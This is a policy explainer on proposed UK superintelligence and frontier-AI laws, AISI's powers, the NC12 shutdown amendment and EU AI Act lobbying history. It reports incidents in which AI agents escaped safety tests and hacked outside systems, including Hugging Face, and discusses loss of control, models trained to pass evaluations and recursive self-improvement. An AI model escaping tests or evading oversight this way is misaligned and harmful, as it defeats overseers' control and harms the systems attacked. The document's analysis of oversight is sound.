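### Resources, skills and accelerants

ControlAI calls the warning signs "precursors" and divides them into three kinds. The home secretary, who would be responsible for the law, would have to list the following precursors in regulations and could add others later.

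| Precursor | What the home secretary must list | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power for AI | Suppliers keep records and report suspicions |
| Skills | Cyberattack, manipulation, acquiring money, developing dangerous technology | Developers take precautions against improving them |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | A complete ban |

Computing power counts only if it comes from equipment designed or set up mainly to speed up AI work, which leaves out ordinary office servers.

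A skill counts only if the system can use it "independently", with people doing little more than supplying access or following its instructions. A system that found its own way into a bank's network would qualify, unlike an assistant that helped a human hacker with each step. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving people into actions that are likely to cause serious harm, though the draft exempts speech protected by human rights law. The last two skills are defined broadly. A system can acquire money if it can get enough to buy "services, personnel or other resources". Dangerous technology includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but also vehicles and robots capable of causing physical harm.

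The accelerant is AI that does a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". AI has this autonomy if it influences the research's aims or methods without a person approving them before each main stage. A company could therefore comply by having someone sign off on each stage beforehand. The draft's provisions on skills treat "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement as no involvement, but those on automated research have no such wording, so approval from a manager who didn't understand the experiments might be enough.

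### What would become a crime?

The draft creates several offences, of which these are the most important:

- intentionally working to develop superintelligence, or to help others develop it;
- doing work that recklessly disregards the risk of either;
- intentionally deploying or operating a superintelligent system;
- intentionally pursuing automated AI research;
- failing to take the precautions that the home secretary requires against improving the listed skills.

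For the first four, an individual could go to prison for life and a company could face a very large fine. For the last, the home secretary would set a separate fine. (The draft contains a slip here, since the clause on that fine refers to the wrong subsection. A Commons committee would presumably correct it.)

The offence of intent would cover work "designed to produce a material improvement" in a listed skill, because such work counts as helping to develop superintelligence. A company that deliberately trained a system to break into networks by itself would be guilty even if it had no interest in superintelligence. It could not cite the benefits it hoped for, a wider research purpose or its own voluntary safety code as a defence. The rule on voluntary codes is consistent with ControlAI's 2023 campaign against the AI companies' scaling policies.

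To prove recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that there was a substantial risk the work could lead to superintelligence, and that the developer either failed to consider that risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable developer with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped.

ControlAI's proposal would make the first of these much easier to prove. A court would presume a substantial risk whenever the work had materially improved a listed skill, meaning that an expert would consider the increase meaningful. No clause makes clear whether a defendant could rebut this presumption. For the second, failing to follow the home secretary's precautions would establish recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary.

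### Example: a coding model that learns to hack

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of £10 billion trains a new model, mostly in Britain, to write better software. The finished model can also break into computer networks without human direction, which the company's previous model could rarely do.

The model can't defeat the army or the police, so it is not superintelligent, and the company would not commit the third offence by deploying it. But the model now has one of the four listed skills, and an expert would surely call the change a meaningful increase.

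If the company set out only to improve coding, it probably lacks the intent required for the first offence. It would face a much greater legal risk if it had rewarded the model for breaking into practice networks, perhaps hoping to sell the model to security firms, because it would have designed the training to improve that skill.

The remaining question is whether the company was reckless. The court would presume that there was a substantial risk, because the training produced the improvement, so the outcome would depend on how the company behaved. The home secretary's precautions would have to cover filtering hacking material out of the training data, avoiding rewards for hacking, and managing other abilities, such as coding, that are likely to carry over into a listed skill. A company would have a good defence if it took all these precautions and acted on its own test results, but it could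 well be convicted if it skipped them or carried on after seeing the hacking scores rise.

The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover in the year before the offence, whichever is greater:

10% × £10 billion = £1 billion

The £18 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below £180 million. If the offence continues, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover:

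£10 billion ÷ 365 = about £27.4 million a day

5% × £27.4 million = about £1.37 million a day

After 100 days, the daily fines could add about £137 million.

The company's staff could also face prosecution. Anyone who was partly responsible for the offence or took part in the work would be treated as having committed it too. To escape conviction, they would have to show that they did not intend to take part in such work, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Judges would consider seniority when sentencing.

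A conviction would also require the court to confiscate, and normally destroy, the models, data and hardware used to develop a superintelligent system. The company's lawyers would argue that no such system existed. If the court disagreed, losing its models and chips might cost the company more than the fine.

### Records, inspections and a treaty

In the same example, the developer might have rented its chips from a cloud company. The home secretary could designate such companies as regulated providers, starting with those that supply a large share of the country's AI computing power. A regulated provider would have to record who its customers were, how much computing power they used and, as far as it knew, what they used it for. It would also have to report its total capacity and its largest users to the government regularly. Every supplier, regulated or not, would have to report any customer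 it suspected of breaking the law.

Inspectors could enter business premises and test AI systems themselves. They could order the developer not to watch or record the tests, presumably to stop it from training its next model to pass them. The home secretary could suspend work that seemed likely to break the law and contribute to superintelligence. If a listed skill was approaching a dangerous level, the home secretary could also order a developer to stop for up to six months at a time, even if it had followed every rule. The draft doesn't provide a specific right of appeal against these orders, so a company would have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

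Under the proposed law, the British government "must seek to secure" a treaty that prohibits superintelligence worldwide. ControlAI wants the treaty to include inspections and measures to induce other countries to join. Ministers would have to hold at least one high-level international meeting in each half of the year and report annually to Parliament. These duties would keep ministers working on the treaty, though the law could not make other governments agree to it.

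### Vague terms and ordinary research

Some of the most serious offences depend on words such as "material", "meaningful" and "substantial". Their vagueness is a concern in a criminal law with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The home secretary could clarify these terms by publishing tests and thresholds, but a result above a threshold would be evidence of an offence, not proof. A developer might not know whether it had broken the law until a court decided.

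The threat to ordinary research seems more serious. The draft sets no minimum level of skill and requires only an improvement. On a literal reading, a university team that trained a small, harmless model to attack a practice network on its own would commit the offence of intent. Government testers who trained a model to find out how dangerous it could become might commit it too. ControlAI requires the precautions to be proportionate to the risk, and the home secretary would have to explain why they went no further than necessary, but neither safeguard applies to the offence of intent. An exemption for approved security research would solve much of the problem, but the draft does not contain one.

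Sobel replies that the ban leaves useful AI alone. Pinsent Masons report that he told the Commons the technology promised "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity", and that superintelligence was different because it would be "an entity in its own right". A LabourList article by a supporter of the campaign argued that a law should redirect companies away from superintelligence, and that Britain could not safely use AI for growth without one. Sobel's reply fairly describes the definition of superintelligence but not the rules on skills, which would affect many companies that only wanted to make a better tool.

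Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) goes further, contending that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the US senator's bill would prohibit. That criticism would not apply to ControlAI's definition, since no existing model can overpower the British state. It is stronger against the presumption of risk. AI agents broke into outside systems without human direction during safety tests in summer 2026, so a developer whose next model was better at hacking would start any trial at a disadvantage.

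### What if Britain acts alone?

A company could avoid the ban by moving its work abroad, because the draft covers only activities in Britain. Moving only the computers may not be enough, since work counts as British if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps takes place in Britain. The law might still cover researchers at Google DeepMind in London who designed a model for training in an American data centre. If the company moved those researchers too, the law would no longer apply, and Britain would lose their jobs and some of its influence over the company.

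ControlAI's answer is to seek similar laws in other countries, and Pinsent Masons report that it is working with legislators there. Sanders' bill would apply where most of the leading companies are based. But until other countries act, Britain would face the drawbacks of a ban without being much safer.

Sobel thinks Britain would benefit anyway. He told MPs that a superintelligence developed in Britain would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to seize control of critical infrastructure. This is a weak argument for a purely national ban, because a system able to defeat the British state from a data centre in Britain could probably do so from one abroad. ControlAI seems to accept this, since its draft would require emergency plans for a superintelligence built abroad.

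The case for the bill therefore depends on whether it would help bring about a treaty, which would have to include the United States and China. Sobel argued in his PoliticsHome article that AI should be part of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and that delaying talks increased the danger. A country that had already banned superintelligence could press others to do so without looking hypocritical. They would have a reason to listen if, as Des Browne argues, no state has an interest in uncontrollable technology.

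Browne's argument works if governments believe that nobody could control a superintelligence. A government that trusted its own developers to control one would have a motive to build it first, especially if it thought its rivals were cheating. British legislation might strengthen the diplomatic case, but it can't settle the disagreement over whether control is possible.

### The "kill switch" amendment

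NC12, a new clause that Sobel tabled for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in March 2026, is narrower than ControlAI's proposed bill. Computer Weekly called the clause a "kill switch" for data centres. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports that Sobel told The Telegraph that superintelligence beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike, and that Britain's lack of preparation was "untenable".

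The full text is in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A secretary of state would need reasonable grounds to believe that three conditions applied:

1. An important computer network or system had suffered a security or operational failure.
2. An AI system running in a data centre had caused the failure or contributed to it, whether by itself or because someone had misused it.
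3. The failure carried a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life on a large scale.

The minister could then order the shutdown of the data centre or of the AI system alone. But the clause says only that regulations "may" grant this power, so a government that disliked the idea could have accepted NC12 and never made the regulations.

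Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line open to the government and practise regularly. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and reduce the risk of another before reopening. The minister would have to explain an order to Parliament within seven days. If officials went in and turned off systems because an operator had broken the rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the requirement or award compensation. These protections are stronger than those in the draft ban.

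The power has two large gaps. It covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so it would not cover a dangerous model that a company was still training or using only internally. That omission is odd, because ControlAI is worried about what companies are building. The power would also be little use against an AI system attacking Britain from a data centre overseas. Sobel told MPs that having data centres in Britain allowed the government to regulate them.

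ControlAI adds that NC12 could be the first law to define superintelligence, as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". This overstates what the clause does. The quoted words come from a list of dangers that ministers would have to cover in reports every six months. They describe a wider group of systems, including those called superintelligent, and no power or offence depends on the wording.

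MPs from several parties backed the amendment. Besides Sobel, seven Labour MPs signed it, including John McDonnell and Dawn Butler. So did the Conservatives George Freeman and Sir Desmond Swayne, Plaid Cymru's Ben Lake, and Iqbal Mohamed, the independent who had opened the Westminster Hall debate on AI safety. A Conservative can more easily support a power that ministers would use only in a disaster than one that restricts research in advance.

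This breadth did not persuade the government. In the debate on 16 June, Narayan pointed to the powers already in the bill, Sobel did not press for a vote, and the bill went to the Lords without his clause. UK Parliament records that the bill passed its third reading there on 2 November and returned to the Commons on 24 November. The two Houses have not yet agreed on a final text, and the Lords are due to consider the bill again on 7 December.

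## Should Britain's AI Security Institute have legal powers?

ControlAI's draft ban and Sobel's shutdown clause would both give their main powers to ministers. The officials who know most about frontier models work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), but they can't make a company do anything. Many people who want a frontier AI law, including some who think a moratorium on superintelligence is unenforceable, would start by giving AISI legal powers over companies.

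### What AISI can do now

AISI tests models that developers choose to share with it. The minister Baroness Lloyd told peers on 4 June that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards because of AISI's findings (Hansard, 2026). In the same debate, Lord Tarassenko said AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at hacking, for safety testing. So an institute without legal powers can still see a dangerous model early, and companies sometimes act on what it finds.

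The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no remedy when a company refuses to cooperate. *Guardrails for growth*, which MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026, points out that a company cooperating by choice can still keep a new model from AISI until it is released, stay silent about an incident, or do nothing if AISI disputes its view that a model is safe. In such a disagreement, AISI can warn the company and tell ministers, but it cannot delay the release.

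The institute has had trouble getting access to models almost since it began. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the Commons science committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models before release. The committee asked the next government to name any companies that had refused access. In 2025 Google delivered Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and in 2026 Anthropic was reported to have withheld its latest model.

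Disclosure became a bigger issue in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, the science committee's chair, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had argued for a British system of AI incident reporting two years earlier.

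### AISI in statute, with a right of access

Tarassenko was worried about AISI's survival as well as its access. It was a unit inside a government department, so a future prime minister who shared President Trump's view of AI governance could repurpose it or shut it down overnight. Andy Burnham abolished that department within two months of the debate, though he kept AISI. Tarassenko had proposed a private member's bill to make AISI an independent statutory body that would test advanced systems before and after deployment and advise the government and Parliament. The bill was not drawn in the ballot.

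Parliament could protect AISI from closure and still leave it reliant on companies' voluntary cooperation. Tarassenko wanted AISI to give expert advice, for example on whether to ban AI designed by other AI, and ministers to act on it. If necessary, they would use "Henry VIII powers", which let ministers change Acts of Parliament by regulation. Labour's lapsed plan would have gone further on access by making the companies' testing agreements binding.

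A law giving AISI a right of access would need to define which models it covered and how long before release companies must provide them. Testers would also need a version with its safeguards removed, to find out what the model could do for someone who got round them. The penalty for refusing access would have to be larger than the cost of a delayed launch.

The main attraction of this design is speed, since AISI already has the testers and the working relationships with companies. But the same people would then be asking a company's engineers for help while also gathering evidence against the company.

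### A separate regulator

Another option is to keep AISI as a scientific body and give enforcement to another body. Some AI governance researchers want a flexible regulator that would apply broad principles only to the development of the most advanced AI. AISI would run the tests, and the regulator would decide whether a company had broken the law and how to respond.

In broad terms, Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash, without assigning blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines. The investigators have legal powers to obtain evidence, which suggests that a technical body can compel access without becoming the regulator.

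A regulator at arm's length from ministers might also be more independent of AI companies. In her letter to Narayan, Onwurah raised the case of Matt Clifford, who organised the Bletchley summit and wrote the government's AI plan. Clifford had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. She called this a clear conflict of interest. But a new regulator would recruit from the same small group of people, so it would also need strict rules about moving between jobs.

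A separate regulator would also compete with AISI for scarce engineers. The separation may protect companies' cooperation with AISI less than its supporters hope, because if the regulator fined a company based on AISI's tests, other companies would treat AISI as part of the regulator.

### Lord Holmes's AI authority

The Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond wants an AI law that covers the whole economy. His private member's bill passed the Lords in 2024 but lapsed because of the general election, and he reintroduced it in 2025. It would create an AI authority to coordinate existing regulators, look for gaps between them and accredit independent auditors. Companies that use AI would have to appoint an "AI responsible officer".

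Holmes told peers in June that AI was rejecting young people's job applications without their knowledge, and that they would have little redress even if they found out. Ministers' "wait-and-see" approach, Holmes said, had left such harms to a patchwork of rules. The best evidence for this comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, which found in 2023, Computer Weekly reports, that no regulator comprehensively monitored AI in recruitment and that nobody directly regulated much of central government's use of it. The institute's Michael Birtwistle told a committee, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that Britain regulates AI "only incidentally and not well", with very few rules on developing, fine-tuning, hosting or selling it.

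The Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in September in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). No single body coordinates the regulation of AI, and developers can pass liability on to the smaller organisations that use their systems. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the committee wanted an oversight body with authority over the entire AI supply chain. Such a body would be more powerful than the coordinator in Holmes's bill.

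In the June debate, several Conservatives objected to a single regulator. Lord Markham thought one body could not act across health, defence, education and the media. Lord Harper, a former minister, preferred a short law requiring existing regulators to apply common principles, and warned against spending years on it, as Parliament had with the Online Safety Act. Baroness Harding wanted a commission on AI first, like Mary Warnock's on embryo research. Lloyd said regulators understood their own sectors, and that ministers had written to 19 of them in January asking for plans to support safe uses of AI.

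Holmes then asked her what happens in a field that has no competent regulator. She replied that all regulation has to balance consistency against other aims, but she did not say where someone such as a rejected job applicant could complain. Holmes's bill is also limited, because its authority would mainly coordinate rules on how people use AI and would not by itself give AISI access to a frontier developer's laboratory. A country could sensibly have both Holmes's authority and a right to test the most powerful models.

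The public would probably accept any of these bodies. Lord Clement-Jones cited an Ada Lovelace Institute finding that 89% of people support an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. That question is too general to help ministers choose between the designs.

### Would companies stop cooperating?

The strongest argument against giving AISI legal powers is that its work depends partly on things that are hard to require by law, such as an engineer's time and candid answers. If those answers could lead to a fine, a company's lawyers would want to approve each one. Lord Young of Acton, another Conservative, added that Anthropic had referred Mythos to AISI without any legal duty to do so. He took this as evidence that companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first. The Labour peer Lord Watson, who has joined ControlAI's campaign, drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that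 Anthropic had chosen not to release Mythos to the public, but the next company might be less careful.

The other fear is that companies would keep new models out of Britain. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical article in UnHerd, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes. Even if stricter rules explain the whole difference between Britain and the EU, they affected about one release in 25. The harm is modest unless the missing model is the one that British cyber defenders most need.

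Some developers seem more open to intervention than their defenders are. Burnham told the Liaison Committee on 30 November that he had spoken directly to the leading labs and had gathered from some people in the industry that "intervention is needed" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). But it is much easier for developers to welcome intervention in general than to accept that a British official may delay their products.

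The Americans may also be reducing the risk for Britain. Two days before the June debate, Trump set up a process for federal officials to vet powerful models before release. Baroness Alexander said the process compelled companies to submit their models, but Lord Taylor of Warwick said it was not mandatory and called for a British version that would be. If companies already have to prepare a model for American government testers, a similar British request would add less work.

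A legal minimum therefore looks workable. Companies that want to sell a frontier model in Britain would have to report serious incidents and let AISI test the model before it goes on sale. Anything beyond that would remain voluntary. Penalties would probably damage trust least if a body other than AISI imposed them. But Britain could not use such a law to inspect a model that an American company never offers in Britain.

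### What ministers did in October

On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced the government's first response to the summer's incidents. Two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government computer systems, and ministers would extend this work. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would plan how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Ministers would also look at how to identify and report near misses. They promised support for British firms that check developers' safety claims.

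The announcement named loss of control, "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight", as a risk to hospitals and utilities. ControlAI had spent almost two years trying to get ministers to take that risk seriously. Narayan told developers that if they could not adequately control the risks, they should "not release the system", but AISI still had no power to stop them from releasing it.

The government then tabled a new clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as learning how AI-related cyber incidents occur and preventing repeats, with regulations and a consultation to follow. Smith describes a far more sweeping clause, which would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests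 and punish those that refuse.

Both accounts could be right, since a broadly worded clause can leave its limits to later regulations. Smith explains that if an energy company or a data centre relied on a model, the clause could bring both the model and its developer within the bill as a critical supplier. This could apply even if the customer had built its own system on an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run.

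That is the closest the government has come to compulsory testing, and it would apply to the American companies that ministers had said Britain could not regulate alone. But because the clause works through customers in essential services, it would presumably not cover a model that a company is still training or uses only internally. The clause also does not seem to give AISI a general right to see frontier models before release.

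Smith also objects to the timing, because the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, and peers had perhaps one day to examine it. The complaint is fair for a power of this size, and campaigners should share it, because the clause could just as easily have been too weak.

It is hard to say how much campaigners contributed. In June Narayan had told MPs that the bill's existing powers were enough for the emergencies in Sobel's amendment. In September peers called again for a "kill switch". Kelly (2026) reports their call in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, along with the objection that British firms would still rely too heavily on foreign technology. The hacking incidents between June and September probably did more to change ministers' minds, but campaigners had already got ministers arguing about this particular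 bill.

### Ten gaps in the rules

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's inquiry ran alongside these changes. Labour MP Liam Byrne chairs the committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. The inquiry began on 13 October with testimony from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The MPs put that testimony to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then questioned AISI and senior officials. They agreed their report four weeks later.

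The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth*, argues that safety rules would support economic growth. The MPs say people will only adopt AI widely if they trust it, and that the summer's incidents damaged that trust. They quote OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to Britain's productivity growth, which they work out as up to £38 billion of extra output annually. These estimates measure the possible gains from AI, not from regulating it, so they don't prove that a law would pay for itself. But they make it harder for ministers to present safety rules as an attack on growth.

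The MPs found ten gaps in Britain's rules, and made recommendations on each. They also set out five approaches that might all be necessary:

- targeted laws against known risks;
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm;
- digital rights, with remedies for people whom AI has harmed;
- criminal penalties for misusing models;
- an international convention on AI safety.

The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious of the domestic measures. Unlike targeted laws, it would cover dangers that Parliament has not foreseen. But a developer might not know how much precaution was enough, which is also a problem with ControlAI's draft ban.

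The committee wants the government to protect and strengthen AISI's access to models and its ability to recruit. It treats the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap, but it insists that AISI "is not a regulator". It says ministers, who answer to Parliament, should use advice from AISI's scientists to decide which risks society accepts. This position fits better with giving AISI a statutory right of access and leaving enforcement to another body than with letting AISI issue fines.

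### AISI's letter and Burnham's guardrails

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and he quoted them to the Liaison Committee the next day. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) reported that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be accelerating development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far the process would go. It might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without any human involvement.

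They believed, again with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as saying that current safety methods have "significant limitations". Self reports that they added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was already under way.

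Tests shortly before release work well for finding out whether a finished product can help someone build a weapon, but they are a poor way to detect that a company's AI is rapidly improving the next model, because that happens inside the company, perhaps months before any release. To give an early warning, AISI would need to know what companies do with models they have not released. The committee had listed the lack of controls on internal use as one of the ten gaps it identified.

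Burnham told MPs that he wanted other countries to agree to four "guardrails":

1. Humans keep control, can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can intervene.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. Developers build AI as a force for good and keep powerful models away from "bad actors".

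He suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI labs, which would help with the problem of internal use if companies had to admit them. As an example of what happens when companies don't have to, Byrne told him that an outside evaluator had published evidence on how Anthropic uses AI to keep AI safe, and that Anthropic had redacted much of it.

Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He had spoken on the Saturday to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He told MPs that public bodies and companies had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

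Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States at a meeting in Miami. Burnham plans to use the year to agree a "compact" on AI built around the four guardrails. The G20 is a useful forum because it includes both the United States and China. But it works by consensus and cannot pass binding rules, so a compact would probably have no more legal force than the Bletchley Declaration. The business committee is already collecting evidence for something stronger, a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027.

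### How far the government has moved

The table lists the ten gaps the committee identified, each with the closest announcement ministers had made by early December. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) describes the liability measure, which was a single bullet point in the Budget of 28 October.

| Gap | Nearest government move |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | None announced |
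| Legal power to get access to models | Testing powers over suppliers to essential services, in the cyber bill |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Support for verification firms; a G20 guardrail |
| Controls on training and internal use | A G20 guardrail on human control |
| Evidence of safety before release | An appeal from Narayan to developers |
| Compulsory incident reporting | Under study; a G20 guardrail |
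| Power to restrict or halt deployment | National security orders to regulated companies, in the cyber bill |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | A G20 guardrail on misuse |
| Liability and redress | A consultation in 2027 on insecure technology |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None announced |

Campaigners for disclosure have gained the most. Ministers now accept that developers should report incidents, and the cyber bill gives ministers a way to require this in some cases. It took PauseAI five months to get from Google the kind of answer that Burnham now says every developer should give.

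The government has contradicted itself on compulsory testing. Burnham endorsed independent checks only days before Reynolds rejected compulsory ones in Britain. Ministers could reconcile these positions by arguing that the rule should be international, so that no country suffers for going first. But Britain would then be asking other governments to agree to checks it was unwilling to impose itself, even though the new clause suggests it can impose some of them.

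ControlAI got the international forum it asked for, but it wanted the forum to discuss a ban. The guardrails would instead allow any company to build superintelligence if it could show that people would remain in control. To people who think such control is impossible, this concedes the most important point to the developers, but it is at least a start for Tarassenko and others who wanted something enforceable.

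Rights groups have gained the least, because nothing in the October measures or the guardrails would help someone wrongly refused a job or a benefit by an algorithm. The government was due to reply to the human rights committee by 14 November. It had still not replied on 17 November, when a coalition of rights and technology groups wrote to Burnham asking for an AI bill with an independent regulator.

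## How did rules for general-purpose AI get into the EU AI Act?

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The Council and the European Parliament added them over the next two and a half years. Campaign groups wanted strict duties on the companies that build the models, and most of those companies wanted light duties or none. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy nearly got the rules removed.

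### A law about uses

The Commission's proposal sorted AI by what people use it for. It banned a few uses, set strict rules for "high-risk" uses in eight areas such as hiring, education and policing, and left nearly all other uses unregulated. A system's "intended purpose" determined whether the strict rules applied.

That works for software that ranks job applicants, but it works badly for a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which can rank applicants, write adverts and translate letters without being built specifically for any of these tasks. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compare the problem to fitting a square peg into a round hole. In practice, the duties would have fallen on whichever business turned the model into a hiring tool.

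Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, proposed stating explicitly that selling a general-purpose system should not, "as such, trigger any of the requirements or obligations" in the Act. It argued that such a system had no intended purpose. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the draft.

### The case for regulating the maker

The Future of Life Institute replied in March 2022 with its own draft articles in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act*. The document uses Slovenia's definition of a general-purpose system almost word for word but draws the opposite conclusion. Under these articles, providers would have to make their systems accurate, robust and secure, assess foreseeable misuse, and keep checking for new risks. An outside body would have to assess each system before it went on sale.

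The Future of Life Institute had two main reasons for wanting general-purpose models themselves to be assessed. First, hundreds of products may depend on a single model, so one flaw can spread to all of them. Researchers had already found anti-Muslim bias in one such system, and a small company using it might discover the bias only after building a product. Second, the small company could do little about the flaw. *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, which the institute published in May 2022, cites a warning from the Dutch group ALLAI that a business might be unable to comply with the high-risk rules if it had not built the model. Assessing the model once would be cheaper than making every customer try.

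The institute accepted that developers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose system, but pointed out that existing product safety law only requires manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable" uses.

France took over the Council chair in January 2022 and reversed Slovenia's approach. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), its May draft covered general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses, and gave their providers some of the duties. The new articles were numbered 4a to 4c, like the institute's proposals two months earlier. The institute may have matched its numbering to the Council's plans, since its May paper mentions that France was considering moving Slovenia's article to 4a. The shared numbering therefore doesn't show that France copied the institute's proposals.

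In October 2022 the catastrophic-risk groups and the rights groups lobbied MEPs together in a letter, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). Its ten signatories included the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society, EDRi and Access Now. They wanted providers of general-purpose systems to meet all the main high-risk requirements, such as risk management, data governance and testing. Businesses using those systems would keep the duties better suited to them, such as human oversight. The letter cited harms that both camps could agree on, namely extremist content, encouragement of self-harm, bias and leaks of personal data, and didn't mention extinction.

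The Council gave them part of what they wanted in its position of 6 December 2022, which brought general-purpose systems into the law but didn't settle what their providers had to do. Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) explains that the Commission would decide later how the high-risk rules should apply to these systems, after a detailed impact assessment. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, so the governments must have agreed on most of this before the chatbot drew wide attention to the subject.

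### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI was lobbying against a high-risk label by then. Three of its staff met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, and the company sent officials a seven-page white paper that September. Perrigo (2023) reported on both for TIME in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, using documents obtained through freedom of information requests.

OpenAI argued in the white paper that GPT-3 was "not a high-risk system" by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The company objected to an amendment that would have classed text or images as high-risk if someone could mistake them for human work. It thought labelling AI-generated content would be enough. It also described its safety measures at length and called its approach "industry-leading".

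The amendment was dropped. "They got what they asked for", EDRi's Sarah Chander told Perrigo. Daniel Leufer of Access Now found it odd that a company would boast of its precautions and then object to a proposal to make them a legal minimum. OpenAI answered that policymakers had asked for its views and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

Perrigo's documents are good evidence of what OpenAI wanted, but weaker evidence that the company changed the law. Microsoft and Google had been making the same argument for longer, and some MEPs disliked the amendment for their own reasons.

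### Parliament's version, June 2023

Parliament had been debating general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, and ChatGPT made the debate more urgent. In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed a high-risk label for systems that write complex text without human oversight. Axel Voss, a German conservative, protested that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all". The Future of Life Institute credits Voss with suggesting an early version of its definition of general-purpose AI, and he wanted the law to cover these systems without treating them all as dangerous.

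Parliament then dropped the general high-risk label and created a separate category, "foundation models", which it defined much as Stanford researchers had. Under its new Article 28b, providers would have to show authorities how they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of models that generate content would have to do more, including publishing a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

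Parliament adopted this position on 14 June 2023. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported the separate category, while Chander thought Parliament had retreated from its earlier, broader plans. Both reactions make sense, because Parliament's text set definite duties for providers, which the Council had postponed, but these were lighter than the high-risk duties civil society had asked for.

### Counting the lobbyists' meetings

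Most of the figures on lobbying come from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The group found that senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023. Industry and trade associations had 84 of them, including ten with Google, while civil society groups had 12 and academics had one.

For Parliament, the group used data that the transparency project Parltrack collected on 12 October 2023. The group counted meetings whose descriptions mentioned AI in any language and used public information to classify the lobbyists. MEPs had registered 277 such meetings that year, two-thirds of them with industry and about a tenth with civil society. The busiest month was March, when Parliament was discussing the high-risk label.

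Corporate Europe Observatory is not neutral. Its report compares technology companies to the tobacco industry and suggests that lawmakers should keep a similar distance from them. But the method is fairly easy to check, and the gap is too wide for a few misclassified meetings to explain. The figures leave out meetings that MEPs didn't register. They also treat industry as one side, although some small-business groups wanted the big developers to have more duties.

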